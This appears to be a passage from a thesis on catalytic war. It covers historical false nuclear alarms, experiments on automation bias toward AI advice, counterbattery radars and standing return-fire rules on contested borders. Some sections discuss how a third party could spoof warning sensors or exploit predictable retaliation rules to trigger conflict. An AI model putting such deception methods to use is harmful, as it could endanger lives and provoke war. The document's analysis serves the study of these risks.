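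A third party could arrange some of these conditions. To mislead an automated battery, it would need to produce a signal that the battery classifies as hostile, as the Tornado did by accident. Against a human crew, it might achieve more by attacking first and letting something ambiguous appear a few minutes later. The second method requires no knowledge of the software. If the Iranian pilots' story is true, two old fighters flying low were enough to produce this effect without anyone intending it.

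## Whether a human check stops a false warning

Investigators have reconstructed cases in which aircraft were fired on by mistake, and in most of them a person fired. Even so, the usual remedy for automated mistakes is to keep a person in the decision. The best support for this remedy comes from nuclear warning, where people have stopped several false alarms that looked serious. But a person may doubt a warning because it makes no sense, because a second sensor contradicts it, or because a procedure requires someone else to agree. A third party trying to set off a war could defeat some of these checks much more easily than others.

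### False attacks on American screens

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, watches for missiles from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that NORAD relied on satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor and on ground radars to track the missile later. Some sensors sent their data directly to four command posts, including NORAD's own. The other three also received NORAD's analysis, so their officers could compare it with the sensor data.

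On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a massive Soviet attack, with over 200 missiles launched from submarines. A simulated attack had got into the live system. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, blames a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead describes test software whose output reached the live display in a way NORAD could not reproduce.

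Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo, the main part of Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the data were inconsistent. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A conference of senior officers ruled the warning false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but according to Forden, the crews who controlled land-based missiles received a preliminary warning.

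A well-known story about this alarm is less reliable. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that a military aide, William Odom, woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called back to say that other warning systems showed no attack. But Forden puts the 9 November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a different night-time warning, on 3 October 1979, about a single missile off Oregon. Gates may have mixed up details of the two events, so the story is weak evidence of how close Carter came to having to decide.

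On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, a screen at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

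A 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

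In both cases, the most important check was a second source of data, which officers used because they had it in front of them. Judgment also helped in 1980, when the pattern of the warning made no sense. Procedure brought the right people into a conference but also kept some of the alert going. In June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

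The bomber crews started their engines because the duty officer had orders to alert them at any indication of an attack. A false signal therefore triggered a preset rule. This did no harm because the crews could switch the engines off, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before launching an attack. An air-defence battery may have no harmless first step, since it responds to a hostile track by launching an interceptor.

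### Soviet and Russian alarms

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 originated in the sensors. New early-warning satellites were aimed at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds toward the satellite, and the system reported several missile launches.

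Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, did not pass the alert to his superiors. Forden quotes him as saying that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". His superiors had repeatedly told him to expect a massive American strike, and he judged the alert by that expectation. The same expectation would have made a false report of hundreds of missiles more convincing, and Forden thinks such a report might have led to a Soviet launch by mistake. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the episode by adding satellites that could view the missile fields from a second angle.

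The Norwegian case of 25 January 1995 involved a real object, a large research rocket that scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought its path resembled that of an American submarine missile. One such missile, exploding high in the atmosphere, could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. The scientists' side had sent out a notice of the launch, but it did not prevent the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear football", a device for consulting his military advisers, for the first time.

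Forden is fairly confident that Russia's satellites reassured Yeltsin by showing no launches from American missile fields. If so, a second sensor was again decisive. But an attack meant to blind the radars would come before the main attack, so seeing no launches from those fields would have been only partly reassuring in the first few minutes. Forden estimates that each of the four alarms, from 1979 to 1995, probably lasted less than ten minutes.

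In 1962, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to a nuclear launch from the submarine B-59. The depth charges exploding nearby were real, and the officers had to decide what they meant without a second sensor to consult. Arkhipov's judgment might not have been enough without the Soviet rule that required his consent, because some of the crew disagreed with him. The officers also did not face a deadline set by an incoming missile, and they could learn more by surfacing.

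### Luck or layers of protection

Brown thought the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall. He told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade" and that its design let human judgment override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in 1980, and that the "total system worked properly" because people correctly evaluated the electronic errors.

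*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of complacency about false alerts.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, points out that the same errors could have happened during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officials would have been more nervous. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid asking whether the command system was badly designed. After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that new rules had made the same mistake impossible, but seven months later a different part failed. Another critic, Bruce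 Blair, argues that American planning in the late 1970s weakened an important safeguard by including an option to launch before anyone had confirmed an attack.

Five successes, counting B-59, are too few to show how reliable human checks are. A check that fails 13 percent of the time would still succeed five times in a row about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and one that fails 45 percent of the time would do so about 5 percent of the time. The record may also be biased toward successes, because a failure might have left few people to study it.

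NORAD's routine work gives more support to the idea of layers. By Hart and Goldwater's count, officers held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms reached the next level, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the level that included the president. If each detection had a 2 percent chance of being mistakenly sent to that top level, the chance of no such mistake in 147 conferences would have been about 5 percent. The officers were good at rejecting false alarms, though most of the detections were probably easy to dismiss. None was a real attack, so the record doesn't show whether the officers would have recognized one.

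The layered view seems stronger for 1979 and 1980, when several groups of officers had independent data and came to the same conclusion. Luck probably mattered more in 1983 and on B-59, where a different person might have decided differently. The 1995 case is hard to classify because outsiders do not know what Yeltsin's advisers told him or how seriously they considered a launch.

### When a machine gives the advice

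Nuclear alarms are too rare to show how often people accept a machine's mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

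Participants gave an initial answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer, while in the rest they received no advice and could not change it. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice, and more often when the aircraft was harder to identify or the adviser was described as well tested. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice, at about 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

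These figures do not directly measure automation bias, because changing an answer was sometimes right. In practice, the participants also got an average of only 2.65 aircraft right out of five, which is barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey group in 9 percent. Counting only trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as practice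 scores and knowledge of AI.

This result is encouraging, and the researchers describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but the study cannot show this. The cadets were volunteers from one country, took part three years after the public did, and followed wrong advice only 20 times in total. They were also better at the task, identifying 77 percent of practice aircraft correctly compared with the public's 52 percent, although the adjusted estimate accounts for this.

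Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because the number of trials suggests that they counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds in which a participant had already given the right answer and kept it. Still, ignoring correct information from a machine can be as deadly as believing its errors. They cite the Vincennes, whose crew fired despite correct data from the ship's computer.

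Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, and in ordinary use it would be, because a well-tested system is more likely to be right. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A third party that gets a false track into a well-tested system creates a similar situation, in which the operator's reasonable trust in the system helps the deceiver.

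A reliable system may make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. NORAD's officers had constant practice at dismissing harmless detections, which a crew would lack if their battery had never given them a false track.

Neither experiment reproduces the job of an air-defence operator, who watches a screen for hours and may have to notice that a system has missed something. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning. Participants also worked alone, and nobody would die if they were wrong. In a real crew, a colleague might catch a mistake, or the commander might insist on following the machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures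 requiring too much trust in an algorithm could cause harm even if individual soldiers are not inclined to over-trust it. Something similar happened with Patriot in Iraq.

Research on senior leaders is mostly theoretical. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that leaders who think of AI systems as increasingly human may treat their output as reasoned judgment and defer to it when deciding whether to go to war. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (Johnson, 2026) warns that AI forecasts in a nuclear crisis could be wrong about an adversary's intentions while appearing certain, and could make unlikely paths to war seem normal. Both concerns are plausible, but the West Point results give some reason to doubt that leaders will inevitably defer to AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, while young members of the public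 leaned toward agreeing.

### How much time people have

A president would have more time than a battery crew in most cases, but not always much more.

| Who decides | Time | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tor operator near Tehran, 2020 | Ten seconds, by an Iranian commander's account | Little beyond the screen |
| Patriot crew in Iraq, 2003 | About a minute | The aircraft's identification signal |
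| Officers at American command posts, 1979 | One minute to notice problems; six to eight to reach a verdict | Direct sensor data and other command posts |
| President, missile from a nearby submarine | Three to seven minutes of warning in the 1960s | Perhaps the first results of a conference |
| President, land-based Soviet missile | 25 to 30 minutes of warning from satellites | Satellites, radars and senior advisers |

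The warning times for presidents come from the National Security Archive. A president would not have all of that time to decide, because officers would need some of it to assess the warning and send out orders. In Gates's version of the 1979 alarm, Brzezinski expected the president to have three to seven minutes to decide. Odom wrote that the false warning of 3 October 1979 had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

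In November 1979 the officers took about as long to reach a firm verdict as a missile from a nearby submarine might have taken to arrive, so a president facing such a missile might have had to decide while they were still checking. The officers noticed the contradictions in the first 60 seconds of the alarm, roughly the time the Patriot air-defence crew had, because data from other sensors were already reaching them. A crew without such data might have learned little more in five minutes.

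A head of state responding to a border incident normally faces no such deadline, so human review is much more promising at that level than at the battery.

### When the warning is meant to deceive

A deceiver who had broken into NORAD's computer and copied the 1979 simulation would probably have failed, because the satellites and radars would still have shown no attack. Fooling those sensors too would have meant making satellites detect heat from missiles that did not exist and making radars in different places track them, which would have been extremely difficult even for a major power. The numbers in the 1980 alarm looked random because a broken chip had produced them, but this clue would not expose a deliberate deception, since anyone designing a false attack would make the numbers consistent.

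Petrov's reasoning is a weaker safeguard once a deceiver knows it, because faking a larger attack would defeat it. It still offers some protection against a third party with only a few nuclear missiles, since leaders who share Petrov's view would be suspicious of such a small strike. Operators of ordinary air-defence batteries have no similar safeguard, because even a single missile or drone crossing a border is a believable attack.

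The Norwegian rocket is the closest of these cases to something a third party could do deliberately. Someone with a large enough rocket could launch it on a suspicious path without tampering with Russia's computers, and Russian radars would correctly detect a real object. Satellites might again show that no larger attack was under way, but they would not show who was responsible if the third party had launched from another country's territory or waters.

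A third party would also wait for a time of high tension, when officers are more likely to believe a false warning. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start in 1979 because tension between the superpowers was low. People can still doubt an apparent attack when tension is high, as they did aboard B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis and when Petrov's alarm came weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. But those were also the two cases that depended most on one person's judgment.

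In the aircraft experiments, wrong advice contradicted a picture that participants could see. A good spoof would change the picture as well. The West Point error rates may therefore be lower than those a deliberate deception would produce, because in the easier rounds cadets could compare the advice with something true. A person who has only the false data can still ask whether an attack makes sense, but a deceiver who has studied the crisis will have tried to make the attack plausible.

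Repeated false warnings could teach crews not to respond. After the June 1980 alarms, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued procedures for confirming a warning before forces moved, according to a military history published by the National Security Archive. Such caution would make a fake warning less likely to succeed, but it could also help a real attacker. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled the false data well could have dealt with a real attack straight afterwards.

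## Artillery radars and standing return-fire rules on contested borders

Armies on contested borders often return fire under standing orders, so their artillery exchanges are the closest available test of whether a third party can use a known rule to make one side fire on another. The shells are usually real, so the doubt is about who fired them and why, whereas NORAD's officers had to decide whether any missiles existed. People applied the rules in all the exchanges described here, and no army has acknowledged letting a radar fire its guns without human involvement.

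### How a radar finds a gun

A counterbattery radar sweeps a narrow beam just above the horizon. When a shell rises through the beam, the radar detects an echo and sends more pulses at the shell over the next few seconds, measuring its distance, direction and height each time. A computer fits a path to these points, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and traces it back to the ground on a stored map.

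Suppose the radar finds a shell 1,500 metres above the height its map gives for the gun, climbing at 250 metres per second and moving forward at 300. Ignoring air resistance, the shell was lower by 250*t* + 4.9*t*² metres *t* seconds earlier. Setting this equal to 1,500 gives *t* ≈ 5.4 seconds, so the gun is about 1,630 metres back along the shell's path. If the ground at the gun is 100 metres higher than the map shows, the correct distance is about 1,530 metres. In hilly country, a poor map can therefore move the computed firing point from one side of a border post to the other.

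Published figures for such radars put the typical error at about 0.3 to 1 percent of the distance to the gun, or 30 to 100 metres at 10 kilometres. The U.S. Department of Defense's *IOTE Report on the AN TPQ 53 Counterfire Radar* found that the American Q-53 located the firing point within the required error in most conditions. However, the radar reported more false targets than the Army allowed, had trouble classifying artillery and rockets, and was not effective at detecting mortar rounds fired in volleys. *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*, from the Pentagon's testing office, adds that the first operational test, in May 2014, also found cyber vulnerabilities. The Army postponed its full-production decision and scheduled a second test for June 2015. Later versions of the Q-53 may perform better.

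Firing at a false target during a war wastes a few shells, but on a quiet border it would be an unprovoked attack. Real shelling is rare there, so most of a radar's detections could be false.

### From a location to a reply

The radar automatically locates the weapon that fired, often before the shell lands. It can then send the location over a data link to a fire-control computer, which checks it against places the army has ruled out, picks a battery and calculates the aim. Some modern guns can point themselves. People normally still approve the mission, and the U.S. Marine Corps manual *Tactics, Techniques, And Procedures for Field Artillery Target Acquisition* sets out the duties of the targeting officer and the radar section leader.

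A trained battery with its guns ready can reply within a few minutes. Removing human approval might save a minute, which matters against a rocket launcher that drives off after firing. But the military case for automatic fire is weaker here than for a warship facing a missile, because the first shells will land either way.

Artillery radar can locate the firing point but cannot identify who fired or on whose orders. To draw return fire onto ground that someone else controls, a third party with a mortar and a truck only has to fire from there and leave before the reply arrives.

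### Yeonpyeong and the rules that followed

After North Korean artillery barrages in January 2010, South Korea had reason to expect shelling near Yeonpyeong, an island close to the sea boundary that North Korea disputes. It then placed Firefinder counterbattery radars on Yeonpyeong and a neighbouring island, according to AFP's *SKorea deploys Firefinder radar after NKorea barrage* (2010).

According to *Military under fire for passive responses* (Jung, 2010), North Korea fired about 150 shells at Yeonpyeong between 2:34 and 2:46 p.m. on 23 November 2010 and about 20 more from 3:12, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korean marines first returned fire 13 minutes after the attack began, which by these times was about a minute after the first bombardment ended. They fired 80 shells in all. The marines had taken cover, and some of their howitzers were elsewhere for an exercise. An official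 at the Joint Chiefs of Staff said nobody could tell at first how many shells had landed because so many had hit separate places.

The radar reportedly did not work properly during the first bombardment, and the marines aimed at barracks and other facilities because they could not target the North's guns. The satellite-imagery company DigitalGlobe cited a newspaper report that the South had fired at Mudo, on the shore, although the rocket launchers were at Kaemori. But the company's image taken three days later shows the probable results of return fire near a rocket battery.

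North Korea has always said that the South started the exchange of fire at Yeonpyeong Island. *Army-People Meeting Marks Anniversary of Victorious Yonphyong Island Shelling* (2012), from the North's state news agency, KCNA, called the shelling retaliation. The South had held a firing drill from the island on the day of the shelling, aiming into waters the North also claims. *UN Command’s Special Report on North Korea’s Artillery Provocation on Yeonpyeong Island* (2011), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the UN Command, the American-led body that oversees the armistice, began its special investigation on 6 December, nearly two weeks after the shelling.

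Jung quotes the defence minister, Kim Tae-young, as saying that the rules already called for more than twice the enemy's firepower. The marines had fired about half as many shells as the North. When lawmakers asked why fighter jets had not bombed the guns, Kim Tae-young replied that he had feared a full-scale war. His successor, Kim Kwan-jin, told troops to act first and report afterwards. The government also adopted a doctrine of "proactive" and "manifold" retaliation even for small attacks, according to the Quincy Institute's *From Punishment to Denial*.

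This standing return-fire rule deliberately shortened the pause for human decision, so it resembles automation. Three later exchanges of fire show how it worked in practice.

### Shells into the sea and onto a hillside

In March 2014 North Korea fired about 500 shells during a drill, and some 100 fell south of the sea boundary. South Korea fired 300 into waters the North claims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North, South Koreas exchange live fire across disputed maritime border*. The South's reply used about three times as many shells as had crossed the boundary, and it hit nobody.

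The exchange of fire on 20 August 2015 came during a dispute between North and South Korea over a landmine that had maimed two South Korean soldiers, and over the propaganda loudspeakers that the South had switched on in response. Kim gives a timeline in *Another 48 Hours*, an analysis for the Asan Institute in Seoul. At 3:52 p.m. a single 14.5-millimetre round hit an empty hillside in the South. At about 4:12 two 76.2-millimetre rounds landed nearby. At 5:04, 72 minutes after the first round and about 52 minutes after the next two, the South fired dozens of howitzer shells at an uninhabited spot 500 metres north of the Military Demarcation Line, the land border.

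Reports disagreed about what the North had fired. *Rival Koreas trade artillery, rocket fire at border* (Macau Daily Times, 2015) included a rocket in an early account. ROK Drop's *More Details Released About Cross-DMZ Fire Incident* compares two South Korean newspapers, one of which cited a defence official as saying radar had detected the path of what seemed to be a rocket. NK News reported three rounds in the second volley instead of two, and 29 shells in the South's reply. It also said the South's army had measured the trajectory to find the probable firing point. DW reported that the North's army denied firing at all and said 36 shells had landed at its posts.

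The South therefore applied its rule before it had publicly settled whether the North had fired a machine gun, a field gun or a rocket. Kim suggests that the delay came from trouble finding the source, slow decision-making or guns that were not ready, and criticizes it for sending a bad signal about the South's readiness. But the North did not fire back, and after several days of talks it expressed regret for the soldiers' injuries and the South turned off its loudspeakers. Kim Kwan-jin, who had told troops to act first, was the national security adviser at the time.

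### Four bullets at a guard post

On 3 May 2020, at least four 14.5-millimetre bullets hit a South Korean guard post in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the North and South Korean armies. Artillery radars are little help with machine-gun fire because the bullets fly too flat and too low, so the soldiers had to work out what had happened from sounds, flashes and marks on a wall.

The defence reporter Yang reconstructed the reply from military officials' accounts.

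| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:41 a.m. | Soldiers hear the impacts |
| 7:51 | The deputy commander finds three bullet marks |
| 7:56 | The battalion commander, on the way to work, orders fire |
| 8:01–8:04 | A remotely controlled machine gun fails three times because of a broken firing pin |
| 8:13 | Soldiers fire 15 rounds from a lighter gun |
| 8:18 | They fire 15 more from the heavy gun, by hand |
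| 9:35 | The South sends the North a message of protest |

The first reply came after 32 minutes, about half of which passed after the order to fire. Much of the delay after the order was due to the broken gun rather than caution. Nobody used the 32 minutes to ask the North what had happened, and the 9:35 message went out more than an hour after the shooting had stopped.

The South Korean and American militaries came to believe that the North had not fired on purpose, according to VOV World's *Both Koreas violate armistice agreement in DMZ shooting*. The United Nations Command (2020) could not determine whether the shots were deliberate, perhaps partly because the North never formally answered its request for information. The Command found that both sides had violated the armistice, the South by firing back. Seoul objected that its soldiers had followed procedure. The finding and the objection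 could both be right, because soldiers can follow their own side's rules and still break an agreement with the other side.

Yang reports in *Will Every Issue Become a Dispute Over 'North Korea-Originated Response'?* that the UN Command also thought 30 rounds were an excessive response to four. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense later called the shooting a provocation in its *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020), although the Joint Chiefs had described it as accidental. Governments may harden their account of a doubtful incident over time, which could benefit a third party that caused it.

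The current rules for soldiers who cross the land border are more gradual. South Korean troops broadcast a warning as North Koreans approach the line and fire warning shots if they cross it, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots after DPRK troops cross military demarcation* (2026). There were 17 crossings in 2025. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the North's leader, complained in October 2026 of 2,780 warning broadcasts and 201 warning shots, according to Bahk's *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'* (2026). If her figures are right, the South broadcast about 14 warnings for each shot, which suggests that most approaches ended without gunfire.

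### Explosions that may not have been gunfire

In August 2011, South Korean marines near Yeonpyeong fired after what they took to be North Korean shelling. The North said the marines had heard blasting at a construction site (Associated Press, 2011). It offered no proof, and it would have had reason to say this even if it had fired the shells.

In January 2024 the North claimed to have caused such a mistake deliberately. The South reported on 6 January that more than 60 artillery rounds had landed near the island. Kim Yo Jong said the North had instead set off 60 explosive charges that sounded like coastal guns and "watched the reaction" (Manila Bulletin, *Kim's powerful sister denies N. Korea fired rounds near border*). The South's military dismissed this as "low-level psychological warfare" (The Independent). Experts interviewed for *Why North Korea claims it hoodwinked Seoul with deceptive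 shelling operation* (NK News, 2024) also doubted the North's account, because the South has equipment that can distinguish shells from explosions.

If the claim is true, the North was practising how to fool a return-fire rule, as a third party trying to provoke a conflict might. A rule tied to radar should have resisted this trick, because a charge exploding on the ground sends no shell through the beam, but the sound could have triggered a rule tied to microphones.

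South Korea's government may also have tried to draw fire from the North. Malis (2025), in *Collusion Among Adversaries*, interprets the 2024 martial-law crisis this way, citing a plan to "provoke the North's attack" at the sea boundary and drones that dropped leaflets over the North. By this account, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government wanted an outside threat to strengthen its position at home, but Kim Jong Un did not respond. This involved only two countries, so it was not catalytic. But an automated North Korean system set to retaliate for any drone would have responded.

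### Who fired first in Kashmir and on the Thai border

Exchanges of fire have been far more frequent on the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. India counted more than 5,000 Pakistani ceasefire violations in 2020, and Pakistan counted about 3,000 by India. Each army generally described its own fire as a reply. In *Line on Fire*, the Indian scholar Happymon Jacob traces many exchanges there to local commanders and to local causes, such as one side building a bunker.

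A radar can show where a shell came from, but not whether it was the first shot. The shell may have been fired in reply to a burst of rifle fire that no radar detected. UN observers have watched the line in Kashmir since 1949, but India stopped cooperating with them in the early 1970s, so no neutral party can routinely check both sides' accounts.

Indian officials have long accused Pakistani troops of firing to cover militants crossing the Line of Control. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Some people suspected that the gunmen wanted a war. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. From 24 April, troops traded small-arms fire across the Line of Control almost every night, and each side blamed the other. India launched missile strikes on 7 May, and heavy shelling followed. The missile strikes followed two weeks of cabinet-level decisions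 and were not triggered by a return-fire rule.

The Thai-Cambodian fighting of 2025 began with a similar dispute. On 24 July soldiers exchanged fire near Ta Muen Thom, an old temple on the border. Thailand said Cambodian troops had flown a drone, approached with weapons and opened fire. Cambodia said Thai troops had advanced and fired first. Within hours Cambodia was firing rockets and Thailand was bombing from F-16s. A mine had injured Thai soldiers the day before. Thailand said it was newly laid, while Cambodia said it was left over from earlier wars.

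There is no good evidence that a third party started either conflict, but one could easily have hidden its role. If both armies already claim to be returning fire, each can blame the other for an extra mortar round, and neither government has much reason to look for another culprit.

### When someone else may have fired

On 3 October 2012, a shell fired from Syria killed five civilians in the Turkish border town of Akçakale. Turkish artillery fired back the same day at targets that the prime minister's office said radar had identified, and reportedly killed several Syrian soldiers. Turkey blamed the Syrian government. Syria's information minister said his government was investigating and pointed out that armed groups were active along the border.

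The rebels could have fired the shell, since they had captured the crossing opposite Akçakale about two weeks earlier, and many of them wanted Turkey to intervene against the Syrian government. But nobody has published evidence that they did, and a stray government round is at least as plausible. Turkey kept returning fire after later shells but did not invade.

A recording leaked in March 2014 suggests Turkish officials had considered faking such an attack. In it, a voice attributed to Turkey's intelligence chief, Hakan Fidan, offers to send men into Syria to fire missiles at Turkey and so create a reason to intervene. The Turkish government confirmed that a meeting had taken place but said the recording had been manipulated. The plan would have been a pretext for war rather than a catalytic war, because Turkey would have been framing Syria for an attack on itself. Nobody is known to have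 acted on the idea.

Israel applied a broader rule on the Golan Heights, which it captured from Syria in 1967. From November 2012 it fired back when shells from the Syrian war landed on its side, at first with a warning shot and later with direct hits. It also held the Syrian government responsible for any fire from Syrian territory, regardless of who fired it.

In August 2015 four rockets landed in northern Israel and the Golan. Israel said the Palestinian group Islamic Jihad had fired them on Iranian instructions, which the group denied. Although by Israel's own account the Syrian army had not fired the rockets, Israel then struck 14 Syrian army positions, as well as a car that it said carried the rocket crew.

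On 21 October 2017 five projectiles landed on the Golan, and Israel destroyed three Syrian army guns. Syria's military said rebels working with Israel had fired at an empty area to give Israel a pretext. Israel's defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, blamed the Lebanese group Hezbollah and said its leader had ordered the fire without telling the Syrian government. Each government accused a different third party of using the return-fire rule. Neither government published proof, and the Israeli military did not publicly support Lieberman's account.

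The best evidence comes from Gaza, where the groups that fired rockets sometimes claimed responsibility. In June 2015 the Omar Hadid Brigade, which supported Islamic State, said it had fired rockets at Israel in revenge after Hamas killed one of its supporters. Israel struck Hamas sites, and its defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, said Hamas was responsible even if the rockets came from rogue jihadists who were challenging it. In August 2016 another small jihadist group claimed a rocket that hit the Israeli town of Sderot, and Israel responded with dozens of strikes, mostly on Hamas.

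These attacks fit the mechanism the thesis describes, since a weak group knew how Israel would respond to a rocket and used that response against Hamas, a rival it could not defeat itself. Israel saw this and responded anyway, because it wanted Hamas to police the territory. The strikes often hit empty posts, Hamas arrested militants, and no war followed in either year. However, a claim of responsibility can be false, these groups may have cared more about hurting Hamas than about starting a war, and Israel and Hamas were old enemies.

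### What automatic return fire would have changed

These judgments are inferences, since nobody can rerun the incidents.

| Case | Probable effect of an automatic reply |
|---|---|
| Yeonpyeong, 2010 | Quicker and better-aimed fire if the radar had worked, and no fire at all if it had not |
| Korea, August 2015 | More dangerous: shells at the firing point within minutes, instead of at empty ground |
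| Korea, May 2020 | More dangerous: an immediate answer to a probable accident, if a sensor had located the gun |
| Line of Control and Thai border | Faster exchanges, with even less agreement about who began them |
| Akçakale, 2012 | Little change, because Turkey already fired where the radar pointed |
| Golan, 2015 and 2017 | Possibly less harm to the Syrian army, because fire would have gone to the launch site |
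| Gaza, 2015 and 2016 | Less damage to Hamas posts, but more danger to people living near the launch site |

In the last two cases the third party benefited from a policy of holding whoever controls the territory responsible for attacks launched from it. A machine that fired only at the launch point would have given Hamas's rivals less of what they wanted. Human leaders chose the wider target for their own reasons. The border cases therefore support the claim that outsiders can exploit a predictable reply, but they offer much less evidence that automation makes this possible. Automation looks most dangerous in Korea, where people twice softened or delayed a reply to something they did not understand.

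Delaying return fire helped only when someone used the extra time. In August 2015, a letter from a senior North Korean official reached Kim Kwan-jin at about 4:50 p.m., 14 minutes before the South fired. It threatened war over the South's loudspeaker broadcasts but also offered a way to end the confrontation. An automatic battery would have fired long before the letter arrived. In May 2020, South Korean soldiers learned nothing new about the North's intent during a 32-minute delay, and they returned fire over what was probably an accident.

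Limits on return fire seem to have achieved more. The South's shells in 2014 and 2015 landed in the sea and on an empty hillside, so the North could stop without deaths to avenge. A programmer could write the same limit into an automatic rule. But a reply that predictably harms nobody may not deter much, and Kim notes that the promise of two or three times the force did not prevent the 2015 attack either. The Quincy Institute sees a gap between the retaliation South Korea threatens and what it would actually do, and recommends proportionate responses that the South could carry out.

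Telephone calls had mixed results. The Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations have a hotline, and after they agreed in February 2021 to observe the ceasefire, firing along the Line of Control nearly stopped for four years. A call between the same two offices ended the fighting on 10 May 2025. In June 2025 Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, privately telephoned Cambodia's former leader Hun Sen to calm their countries' border dispute. Hun Sen released a recording in which she criticized a Thai general. Fighting began on the border five weeks after the leak, and a Thai court later removed her from office.

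## Whether a provoked engagement grows into a war

The argument that automation makes catalytic war easier is weakest at the step from a single engagement to a war. Return fire on the Korean border and on the Golan Heights did not lead to war, even when it may have been aimed at an army that had not fired first.

### Incidents that governments absorbed

On 17 September 2018, Syrian air defences firing at Israeli jets shot down a Russian surveillance plane, killing all 15 people on board. Russia's defence ministry said the Israeli pilots had used the plane as cover, which Israel denied. There is no good evidence that Israel intended this, but the result was close to what a catalyst would want, because an Israeli raid had led Syria to kill Russian soldiers. Syria was Russia's ally, so a war between them was never likely. President Vladimir Putin attributed the loss to a chain of accidents,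 and Russia responded by giving Syria better air-defence missiles.

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two civilians in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports and Ukraine's president blamed Russia. Poland raised the readiness of some units but did not strike anyone, and its NATO allies, with whom it has a mutual defence treaty, also waited for the evidence. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders were saying that a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the deaths.

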